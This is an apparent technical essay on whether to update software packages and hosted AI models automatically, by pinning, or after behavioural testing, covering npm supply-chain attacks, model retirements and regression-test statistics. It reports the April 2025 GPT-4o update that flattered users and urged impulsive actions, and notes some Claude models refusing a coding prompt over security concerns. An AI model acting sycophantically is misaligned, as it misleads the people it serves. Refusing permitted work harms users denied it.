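The main objection is that a channel that delivers fixes to everyone can deliver a bad update just as efficiently. Attackers used npm to do this on 8 September 2025. Josh Junon, who helped maintain some of npm's most popular packages, received an email telling him to update his two-factor authentication, the second check npm makes at login. He wrote afterwards, in posts quoted in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, that the email "looked very legitimate" and that he'd had a stressful week. The link led to a copy of npm's login page, which captured his password and one-time code. The attackers locked him out by changing the email address on his account, then began publishing bad updates to his packages.

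Attackers added malicious code to at least 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. The code ran in web browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attackers. One of the packages was `debug`, which records what a program is doing. Pinckney and colleagues had found more than 570,000 packages that depended on it, directly or through other packages. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025), the malicious version 4.4.2 was otherwise identical to the previous PATCH release. The attackers had chosen a version number that caret and tilde ranges for the current release would accept.

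Publication began at about 13:00 UTC. Aikido, a Belgian security firm that scans new releases, spotted the code and contacted Junon, who replied at 15:15 that he knew and was cleaning up. npm removed `debug` 4.4.2 during the day. Projects that installed from an existing lock file did not receive it, but those that resolved their dependencies afresh that afternoon could have. On 13 September Junon released a clean 4.4.3, mainly to replace copies of 4.4.2 that companies had stored on their own servers. The version ranges that had allowed 4.4.2 also allowed its replacement, but developers still had to rebuild any web page code they had produced from the bad version.

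A worse attack followed within a week. A worm named Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. GitHub reported in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it had removed more than 500 packages. In its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised organisations both to pin their npm dependencies to known safe releases from before 16 September and to turn on automated security updates.

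The bad update to GPT-4o was an accident. OpenAI rolled it out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

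OpenAI had tested the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive results. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it had expected the change to be subtle.

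The withdrawn version of GPT-4o was the one used in ChatGPT. In the API, the deployers who could have received it were those using `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, described as an alias for the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed this link in its note on the previous update, from 27 March, which it said was available in the API as the newest snapshot of `chatgpt-4o-latest` and would come to a dated model later. OpenAI named no API model in its notes for 25 and 29 April, so we can only infer that the alias ever pointed to the sycophantic version. The dated GPT-4o snapshots were separate models, so deployers who had named one of them had no reason to be affected.

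In both cases the supplier could also withdraw the bad version centrally, within about a day of deciding to. This is a fair point in favour of automatic updates, although the users who updated first had already been exposed to it.

### Automatic updates after a delay

One compromise is to accept updates automatically, but only once they have been public for a while. JavaScript tools adopted this idea quickly after the attacks of September 2025. That month pnpm, an alternative to npm that uses the same registry, added a setting for this, `minimumReleaseAge`. Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, explained in *pnpm 10.16* that in most such attacks the registry removes the malicious version within an hour. Since version 11, pnpm has waited 24 hours by default. npm added a similar setting, `min-release-age`, in February 2026, but according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* it has no effect until a project sets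 it.

Update bots, which propose new versions as changes to a project's files, now also delay updates. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has held ordinary updates for three days by default. Renovate, another bot, can also delay updates to transitive dependencies. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* explains that when the bot rebuilds a lock file, it gives npm a cut-off date so that npm ignores newer versions.

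Any project that waited one day before adopting new releases would have avoided `debug` 4.4.2. A delay also holds back good fixes, so GitHub lets Dependabot propose security updates immediately. Fixes that nobody has identified as security fixes are still delayed.

Much of the detection of malicious releases does not depend on victims, so it would continue even if everybody waited to update. GitHub scans every new version on npm for malware and has people review the detections, and firms such as Aikido also run scanners. A patient attacker could still outlast the delay. A paper by He and colleagues cites a 2020 study that put the average time to take down a malicious package at 209 days. Kochan's figure of one hour is much shorter, but it was for recent attacks on popular packages, which many people watch. A wait of one to seven days offers good protection against such attacks but little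 against a well-hidden one.

For models, deployers have to create the delay themselves by specifying a snapshot and switching to a new one some time after it appears. They can't do this with an alias, because the provider decides when an alias switches to a new snapshot.

Some faults in models do surface quickly. OpenAI saw the sycophancy within three days and fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna three days after release. In June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring showed more answers being flagged for their content. A deployer who always waited a week would have avoided all three. Other faults last longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem in ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, and did not restore the old level until 4 February.

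Many users shared these faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, and deployers who waited could learn from what happened to them. Waiting doesn't help when a fault appears only in one deployer's product. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give, among other things, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. Most readers would welcome this, but it could break a company's software that asks the model to summarise customer complaints and then copies each bullet point into a separate row of a spreadsheet. If the model answers in a paragraph, there are no bullets to copy and the rows stay empty.

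No scanner would flag the new model for this, other customers would have no problem to report, and OpenAI would have no reason to withdraw an update that was working as intended. The company would learn nothing by waiting a month unless it tested the new model on its own complaints during that time.

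## The case for pinning and updating by choice

People who favour pinning want every update to start with someone's decision. They accept that most updates are improvements, but they want to be ready for the one that isn't. A team that uses exact versions knows what it is running and can examine each update before accepting it. If something breaks afterwards, the team has few possible causes to check and can return to the previous version. If the company with the complaints spreadsheet had been able to specify a fixed snapshot, its rows would have kept filling until somebody decided to change models.

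### A faulty release under a range and under a pin

Renovate's *Should you Pin your JavaScript Dependencies?* makes this argument using a made-up package, `foobar`. A project is running version 1.1.0 when the maintainer publishes 1.2.0, which contains a fault.

Suppose the project's tests can catch the fault. If the project has the range `^1.1.0` and no lock file, the next fresh installation brings in `foobar` 1.2.0. The tests then start failing on the main branch, the copy of the code the whole team works from, even though nobody on the team has changed anything. Several other packages may also have changed version since the tests last passed, so someone has to work out which one is responsible and then pin `foobar` by hand to keep 1.2.0 out.

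If the project had pinned `foobar` at 1.1.0, the main branch would have stayed as it was. The update bot would have opened a pull request, a proposed change that the team can test and review before merging. The tests would have failed on that request, and the team would have left it unmerged and waited for 1.2.1.

According to Renovate, it is more common, and more dangerous, for the tests to miss the fault in `foobar` 1.2.0. With the range, that version goes into production without anyone deciding that it should, and the team starts looking for the cause when users see errors. With the pin, somebody at least has the chance to read the release notes first. They may well miss the fault too, but the project's history contains a separate change from 1.1.0 to 1.2.0. The team can undo recent changes one at a time until the errors stop, then reverse only the one that caused them.

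Pinning can produce a stream of update requests, which Renovate's documentation calls "noise". A developer who looks after several projects might get ten new pull requests every day. The documentation suggests limiting the bot to weekends, grouping related packages, or merging some updates automatically once the tests pass. An update to a tool that only checks code style, for example, can hardly break anything in production. A team that merges updates automatically for most of its packages has come close to automatic updating, except that each update must first pass the team's own tests.

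### Pinning with and without a lock file

A lock file would also have kept 1.2.0 out, even with the range `^1.1.0` in `package.json`, and it covers transitive dependencies. Renovate recommends that applications use both pinned versions and a lock file, because people can't easily see what is happening in a lock file alone. Useful fixes can go unnoticed because the range appears to accept them while the lock file holds them back. Eventually somebody decides the file must be out of date and refreshes all of it. Dozens of packages change together, the tests fail, and the team has to search through the differences to trace the failure to `foobar`.

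A developer known as LinusU objected that exact versions in `package.json` give a false sense of security. Someone who pins Express, a popular web framework, is protected from a bad release of Express but not from bad releases of its 30 dependencies. LinusU considered a lock file better in every way. Renovate conceded that pinning covers only direct dependencies, but replied that a developer who chooses a well-run package partly delegates to its maintainers the care of everything it depends on.

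The simulation by He and colleagues later showed that LinusU had the better argument on security. Renovate's point about visibility still holds, but a team could get much of the same benefit from a lock file by updating one package at a time and saving each update as a separate change. Renovate also stands to gain from pinning, because a project full of exact versions needs a bot to keep it current.

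### Unpinned model names as a code smell

A deployer can apply the same method to a model by writing a snapshot's name in its code and reviewing any change to that name. This produces far fewer updates to review, since a product usually relies on only a handful of models. But a reviewer considering `foobar` 1.2.0 can read the lines of code that changed, while a model update shows only that one name has replaced another.

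Researchers at two Montreal universities class the failure to pin a model as a "code smell", a habit that lowers the quality of software without necessarily being a bug. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) described five code smells in programs that call large language models. A longer study, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), expanded the list to nine.

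Both papers define "No Model Version Pinning" as calling a model by a moving alias instead of an immutable version. In their example, the faulty code requests `gpt-4o` and the corrected code requests `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. They argue that when code uses only the alias, the provider can change the weights, prompts or safety filters without notice, and developers can't tie an old result to the model that produced it. They advise developers to specify an immutable version, record it with the other details of each run, and change it only through a controlled process.

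To find the smell, the researchers built a tool that reads Python files without running them. It looks for calls to a language model, then tries to find the model's name in the same file, whether in the call itself, a variable or a simple list of settings. If the name is an alias or the general name of a model family, the tool raises an alert. It doesn't follow names from one file to another, so it can raise a false alert or miss a real case when a project sets its models in a shared module.

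| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects examined | 200 | 692 |
| Projects with at least one alert for this smell | 72 (36%) | 381 (55%) |
| Alerts for this smell | 2,472 | 15,100 |
| Alerts that were correct, in a checked sample | 22 of 23 | 84 of 97 |
| Real cases that the tool found, in a checked sample | not measured | 84 of 98 |

The rise from 36% to 55% doesn't show that developers have become more careless, because the researchers revised the tool between the studies and lowered the number of GitHub stars a project needed for inclusion from more than 20 to three. In the larger study, the smell was the most common of the nine and accounted for over half of all alerts, but the alerts came from only about 3% of files. Mahmoudi and colleagues suggest that once a project adopts an alias, its developers copy it from one call to the next. The repair can therefore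 be small. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend sending every model call through one shared piece of code that accepts only pinned names, and having the automated tests reject aliases.

These figures describe public code on GitHub, which includes prototypes and research projects that nobody depends on. Model names are also hard to classify. A detector that expected every snapshot name to include a date would wrongly flag `claude-sonnet-4-6` as unpinned. Most importantly, neither study measured how often an unpinned name led to a failure, and Mahmoudi and colleagues left the effects of the smells on working software to future research. The papers are good evidence that developers commonly call models by alias, but the claim that this harms their products is supported only by argument.

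### Hosted models have an end date

The main objection to pinning a hosted model is that it only postpones the change of behaviour, because the deployer can keep the pinned version only until the provider retires it. The snapshot that both papers use as their corrected example, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, will stop working on 14 January 2027. By contrast, an npm release normally stays available, although its author can withdraw it in the first 72 hours.

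Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a recent example. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the snapshot `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and did so on 30 November. Requests to Anthropic's own API under that name or the short name `claude-sonnet-4-5` now return an error. A deployer who had pinned the dated snapshot, as advocates recommend, had 61 days to move to another model.

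Notice periods differ between providers and between types of model. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic promise, along with recent dates and an older retirement listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | `gpt-image-2`: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
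| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-4.5-preview: 14 April to 14 July 2025 |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

Google gave about 15 weeks' notice before shutting down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models on 1 June 2026, but only 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It announced the deprecation of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its release notes on the day it began rerouting requests. Hosting companies that offer other developers' models may have their own schedules. DigitalOcean, for example, normally gives 14 days' notice by email, though it may adjust this for commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

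Customers can't always rely on a promised minimum notice period when planning. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its remaining GPT-4o snapshots and for GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum for generally available models, and its list of deprecations gives no reason. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, but the company has since shortened that minimum. However, it publishes an earliest likely retirement date for each current model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5, so customers can plan well before any formal notice.

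The recommended replacement may not last long either. In August 2026 OpenAI was directing users of three older image models to `gpt-image-2`, but on 10 November it announced that it would retire that model too. Deployers who switched promptly now have to move again by February.

A few deployers can avoid the deadline. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own machines can keep it indefinitely, much like an installed npm package. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again someday, but this doesn't help a deployer who needs one now.

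### What two forced moves cost Tursio

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how model retirements affected their company, Tursio. Its product lets office workers question a database in ordinary English. A language model turns each question into operations that the database carries out, such as filtering, grouping and sorting. Each question requires 33 model calls on average, and the company had more than 100 installations handling thousands of questions a day.

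Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would shut this model down a year later. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI deprecated in April 2025 with three months' notice, and then to GPT-4.1.

The team had refined its prompts, the written instructions sent to the model, on GPT-4-32k, so it is unsurprising that they passed every test on that model. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Both newer models misread a column called `TIMES_LATE` as a measure of time. GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step when a question asked how something had changed "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which the rest of the software could not interpret.

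Tripathi and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to a deliberate change by OpenAI. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less about what the user had left unsaid. OpenAI warned in its guide to the model that developers would need to revise some prompts. Tursio replaced its prompt for extracting filters, which was a few lines long, with one that specified the output format, included an instruction to infer missing columns, and gave worked examples. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

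The team also prepared for the next move. It drew up 110 test questions from hundreds of real workloads and sorted them into easy, moderate and hard. The hard ones included questions that earlier model changes had broken because part of the request was only implied. The team now migrates in five steps:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model and note the failures.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind those failures.
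3. Use the provider's prompting guide for the new model to decide what to change.
4. Run the questions again, and repeat the rewriting until all of them pass.
5. Run the product's ordinary regression tests. If any fail, add similar questions to the test set and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months. Tripathi and colleagues report that the new method reduces this to a couple of weeks.

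This is one company's estimate, and the test set may not account for all of the improvement. The team had more experience by the later move, and both newer models had some of the same faults, so earlier work could have carried over. Tursio also made its position worse by moving to a preview model, which OpenAI now advises against for critical products unless the customer can migrate quickly. Still, the account roughly indicates how much time a deployer needs, which can be compared with the notice providers give.

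### Whether a pin lets the deployer choose the date

Advocates of pinning can argue that a pin is useful even though every hosted snapshot will disappear. While the provider serves both the old model and its successor, a deployer can run the same requests through both, fix its prompts and switch when it is ready. OpenAI recommends this comparison before any switch. Tursio's customers could stay on GPT-4-32k while the team worked on its prompts. If Tursio had used an alias that moved to a new model without warning, its customers might have been the first to discover the misread columns and missing sorts.

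The time available for migration depends on when the deployer starts. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and began sending Gemini 3.7 Flash requests to it on 8 October. A deployer who started testing on the release date had five weeks, enough for one of Tursio's later migrations but probably not for its first. Waiting for the deprecation notice left no time. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, about as long as Tursio's first migration took, so a team that has no test set when the notice arrives has little time to spare.

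The deployer also needs time after the switch to find problems, because it can return to the old model only while the provider still serves it. A company that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to a newer model on 25 November had five days to find a problem and switch back. If a customer reported a fault on 2 December, the company would have had to fix its prompts or try a third model. By contrast, the team in Renovate's example could return to `foobar` 1.1.0 whenever it found the fault.

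Sometimes the deployer has time but no suitable model to move to. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer asked what would replace Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro in production after their scheduled end on 17 June 2026. The next-generation models available were still previews. Google kept the 2.5 models running past that date. In September it said it would serve them "until further notice", but only to people who had already used them. According to Releasebot, Google gave that notice on 2 November, 29 days before it began rerouting requests for both models.

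A deployer can also miss the announcement. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API, but it tells those on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates there. Some of those platforms set different dates. OpenAI includes a `shutdown_date` in the model information that programs can request, so a deployer can set up an automatic warning. Without a warning, a customer who opted out of Microsoft's upgrades may learn about a retirement from error messages.

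Pinning offers no protection when the provider doesn't support it. People who used GPT-4o through ChatGPT in April 2025 could not refuse the sycophantic update, and Microsoft's customers can't opt out when it replaces a preview model. A deployer in that position can test an update only after receiving it, unless it switches to a supplier that offers fixed snapshots.

Where a pin is available, its value depends on how the deployer uses the time it gives. Tursio had a year's notice for its first move and still needed a couple of months of work. Tripathi and colleagues credit the later improvement to the 110 questions and the routine built around them. A team can prepare both before any retirement notice arrives.

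## The case for testing behaviour before every update

Deployers can use a set of test questions like Tursio's to decide whether to accept an update at all, as well as to speed up a migration. People who favour this approach want the deployer to write down what it needs the model to do, test the new model for those behaviours, and switch only if the new model still shows them. They disregard the version number, because a minor update can fail the tests and a whole new generation can pass them.

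Testing before every update still depends on pinning, because the old model has to stay in place while the deployer tests the new one. It adds a rule for deciding when to switch. Programmers have long used such a rule in regression testing, where they keep a set of tests that the current version passes and run it on each new version. In ordinary software, one failed test usually points to a fault that somebody can find and fix, but this is less true of hosted models.

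### Why ordinary regression tests fit models badly

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied how changing the model affected one simple task, labelling a text as toxic or non-toxic. They used 1,000 online comments, 174 discussions from GitHub and five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released over 18 months. They wrote four prompts: a bare instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed description of toxicity, and the bare instruction with two worked examples. They counted each pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave ten.

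Accuracy fell in 59% of the combinations tested. The move from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` raised average accuracy on the comments by about 12 percentage points and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by about 17. The task was the same for both, so a deployer who handled one kind of text but tested on the other would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the update.

The study found that models need to be tested differently from other software, partly because individual answers change so often. Across the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, and nearly every update that raised accuracy also broke at least one answer that had been right. A rule that blocked an update for any failed case would therefore block almost all of them. But an overall score doesn't show which kinds of cases got worse. On the GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions involved toxic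 texts, which made up only 42.5% of the set, so a moderation service could have let through more abuse while its average score still looked acceptable. Ma and colleagues recommend testing by "slices", groups of similar cases, and raising an alarm when a group's score falls by more than a set amount.

The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. When `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` replaced `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301`, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the bare instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the worked examples. A test result therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and a team has to record the versions of both.

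The third reason is that a team can't catch every regression by testing only the cases where a model's answers vary randomly between runs. 64% of the regressions came on cases where the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) likewise reports no single signal that identifies the cases an update will break.

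The models in the study are long out of date and the task is narrow, so its percentages are a poor guide to current updates. But the three difficulties don't depend on the particular models, and later researchers working on testing have had to deal with all of them.

### Written requirements, grouped tests and a gate

Ma and colleagues did not say how a deployer should turn test results into a decision. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, proposed a procedure for this, with four steps:

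1. Write down the behaviour that the product needs, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. Chishti and colleagues call these requirements "production contracts".
2. Sort the test prompts into groups according to what would go wrong if they failed. Run each prompt several times, and record the model, the time and the version of the prompt.
3. Score each group separately and compare the score with that group's threshold.
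4. If any group misses its threshold, block the update until someone has reviewed it. The team can then revise the prompt, change the surrounding software or fall back on another model, and test again.

The gate is the automatic check that blocks the update. Chishti and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that writes server-side code for an application. Some of the assistant's output is in JSON, a strict text format for exchanging data between programs.

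| Test group | How the team checks the output | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Complex code that works with a database | Run the code against test cases | More than 95% pass, and certain mandatory tests must all pass |
| Structured output | Check that the JSON is valid | 100% valid |
| Security | Run standard security audit tests | No violations |

Separate thresholds matter because gains in one group can hide losses in another. Suppose the database, JSON and security groups each have 100 tests. The old model passes 96 database tests and all the others, for a total of 296. The new model passes all the database and security tests but only 97 JSON tests, for a total of 297, so it looks slightly better overall. The gate still blocks it, because the program that reads the JSON would now fail on three requests in every hundred.

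Chishti and colleagues tried the idea with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, running each prompt three to five times. The prompts covered login and password functions, checks on input data, and structured output. The login and database code stayed consistent across the models, but the structured output varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in unrequested information, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and three models cited security concerns and returned empty JSON for a prompt that Haiku 3.5 answered.

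The trial had serious limits, most of which Chishti and colleagues acknowledge. They generated the responses by hand through Claude's web interface, which shows a model's name but no fixed identifier and offers no control over randomness. The paper lists failures without giving pass rates for each group. Some of its comparisons are between small and large models, which is a bigger change than most updates. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent change by the provider. Chance could explain it equally well, since a model that fails a test 20% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

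The trial shows that a few people can write requirements and use them to find real incompatibilities in a modest number of prompts. No one has tested whether a gate would block the right updates and admit the rest, and the answer depends heavily on how many times the team runs each test.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team runs one test case ten times on each model. The old model passes nine times and the new one passes seven. The pass rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, but the difference is only two runs.

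Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the two models were equally reliable, the four failures would be equally likely to fall on any four of the 20 runs, and there are 4,845 such combinations. The new model has three or four of the failures in 1,410 of them, and the old model does in another 1,410. Together these make up 58% of the total, so two equally reliable models would show a gap at least this large more often than not.

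With 50 runs of each model and the same pass rates, the probability falls to 2.3%, below the conventional 5% threshold for evidence of a real difference.

| Old model | New model | Probability of such a gap by chance | Runs for one test case | Runs for 200 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 58% | 20 | 4,000 |
| 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 2.3% | 100 | 20,000 |

Smaller drops take far more runs to detect. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a system for testing AI agents (models that work through a task in several steps, using tools), gives a standard formula for the number of runs *n* that each version needs:

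*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* is the old pass rate and *q* the new one. The two constants set the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of missing a real drop at 10%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% requires about 65 runs of each version, a fall to 80% about 215, and a fall to 85% about 745.

The cost of testing varies widely between products. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 50 test cases with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for each regression check. But Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents a run. The 20,000 runs in the table would cost about $600 at that price and $100,000 at $5 a run. A team can halve the cost by reusing stored results from the old model, provided that nothing about that model has changed since.

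The system can also run sequential tests, in which the team checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough either way. Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78% in the experiments. The system also has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the runs so far aren't enough to decide. For example, 45 passes in 50 runs are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If the requirement is 85%, the team can't yet tell whether the model meets it, but could if the pass rate were the same over 200 runs.

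A requirement of no violations is especially hard to confirm. A model that breaks a security rule in nearly 6% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing 50 runs without a violation. To keep the chance of missing a 1% violation rate to 5%, the team would need about 300 runs.

Testing hundreds of cases separately also produces false alarms. Even if the two models were identical, 200 comparisons at the 5% level could produce up to ten apparent differences. Bhardwaj uses a correction that sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows. With 200 cases, the most extreme result would need a probability below 0.025%, and the drop from 45 to 35 passes would no longer be statistically significant.

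Grouping similar cases helps here. Fifty cases with ten runs each give 500 results per model, and a fall from 90% to 70% over that many results is clear. But one case can go from always right to always wrong and lower the group's score by only two points, which is a good reason to make the few most important cases mandatory, as in the code assistant's database group.

Running each version once, even on a large test set, can't reliably detect small changes in performance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not make the scores stable. With this much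 variation, a team needs about nine complete runs of each version to detect a change of two points, and 36 to detect a change of one. A significance test on one score from each version doesn't solve this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which such tests found "significant" differences between identical systems in up to 26% of comparisons.

### Releasing an update in stages

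A team that is satisfied with its test results can still limit the damage if those results prove misleading. Anthropic advises developers who are changing models to test in a development environment, away from real users, before moving to production. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) defines two stages between that testing and a full switch.

In a shadow deployment, the new model receives the same live requests as the old one, but users see only the old model's answers. The team records the new model's answers to see how it handles real questions without exposing anyone to its mistakes. This requires running both models, and the team can't see how users would react to the new answers. If the model can act, for example by issuing refunds, the team also has to disable those actions for the new one, or customers might get two refunds.

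In a canary release, the new model answers a small share of users' requests. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. If the results get worse, the team sends all requests back to the old model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends automating this switch. It also says teams need live trials as well as prepared tests, because a change can do well on a chosen set of examples and badly on the unusual documents that real users send. For software in regulated fields such as healthcare, Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends that teams decide, before a limited release begins, which results would stop it.

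A canary release catches a fault only if the fault occurs during the trial and someone notices it, so it catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a product answers 5,000 questions a day and sends 5% of them to the new model for 48 hours, the new model answers 500 questions. A fault that affects one question in 100 will almost certainly occur at least once, whereas one that affects one in 1,000 has about a 39% chance.

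A team that returns to the old model also has to restore everything that changed with it. If Tursio had gone back from GPT-4.1 to its previous model but kept the rewritten prompts, it would have been running a combination it had never tested. Teams should therefore save the model name, prompts and other settings as one configuration. A staged release also has to finish well before the old snapshot retires, and deployers who use an alias can't stage a release.

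The recommended percentages and durations for staged releases come more from experience than from research. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that staged release is standard practice for software but has had little formal study for models when the incoming requests are also changing.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

The weakest part of the approach is the list of requirements, because a deployer can test only for behaviour it knows it relies on. The company with the complaints spreadsheet might have tested whether the summaries were accurate and polite, and the update that removed the bullet points would have passed. Nobody had thought of the bullet points as a requirement, because they had always been there.

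Chishti and colleagues concede that they wrote their prompts by guessing what might fail, and that they have no measure of how much of a product's behaviour a test set covers. Programmers can check which lines of code their tests have run, but there is no comparable check for everything people may ask a model in ordinary language.

Researchers offer partial remedies. Zhou recommends keeping a fixed regression set that includes past failures, regularly searching for new ways to make the system misbehave, and adding each one as a test. The set then grows to reflect what has gone wrong, but a new kind of failure has to happen once before it is included. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed one. A fresh set would also help a team like Tursio's, which rewrites its prompts until every test question passes, because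 after enough rewriting a perfect score mainly shows that the prompts suit those questions.

A shadow deployment can reveal requirements that nobody listed, because the team can compare the two models' answers without first deciding what to look for. Abbas and colleagues propose counting how often the type of outcome changes, for instance from answering a request to refusing it or passing it to a person. A change isn't necessarily a fault, but the team can use these changes to choose which requests to read. This count would have missed the vanished bullets, since both models answered. Someone comparing a few dozen pairs of summaries would probably have seen the difference.

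### Thresholds and graders

Teams also have to choose the thresholds a model must meet. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set theirs by intuition, and they warn that strict thresholds may produce too many false alarms while lenient ones let serious regressions through. A team can use statistics to check whether a model meets a 95% threshold, but it still has to judge whether 95% is good enough.

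Abbas and colleagues regard such limits as value judgements. They argue that a company shouldn't set the limits alone, because it has an interest in lenient ones, particularly when mistakes harm its users. It should at least publish the limits with its reasons. They add that a limit should hold for each affected group of people as well as on average, and that passing a gate never proves a system safe. These warnings are fair, but they aren't reasons to do without a gate, because a deployer that accepts untested updates also accepts an unknown rate of failure.

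A program can check whether an answer is valid JSON or code that passes its tests. To judge whether a summary is accurate or a reply is tactful, many teams use a second model as a grader, and that model also has versions. If a team changes the grader and the product's model together, a stricter grader can make a good update look like a regression, and a more lenient one can hide a real regression.

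Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals to measure the effect of replacing a grader with a newer version. The new version of Qwen was more lenient. The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals differently, and seemed stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific justification for each. A team that checked only Mistral's average score would have seen a modest rise and missed that the model had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad.

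Zhang and Yang's remedy is to run a new grader on a fixed set of examples before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls. If the scores bunch together, the team should reject the grader. If their order has changed, it should keep the old grader or score everything again with the new one. If the scores have only moved up or down, it can adjust for the shift. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-off points after seeing much of their data, but the check also gave sensible results on two later pairs of models.

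A grader can also change during continuous monitoring, so a falling score might mean a worse product or a stricter grader. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two by regularly giving the grader a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. If the grader's scores for these answers change, the grader must have changed. In Li's experiments, this method detected the replacement of one Gemini model by another in all 60 trials and never attributed the change to the product. The whole monitoring system, which uses a cheap grader for every answer and an expensive one for a sample, cost about 64% as much as using the expensive grader throughout.

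For a single update decision, a simpler precaution is to pin the grader and have it score both models' answers on the same day. Any grader bias that affects both models equally then largely cancels out.

### What a small team can afford

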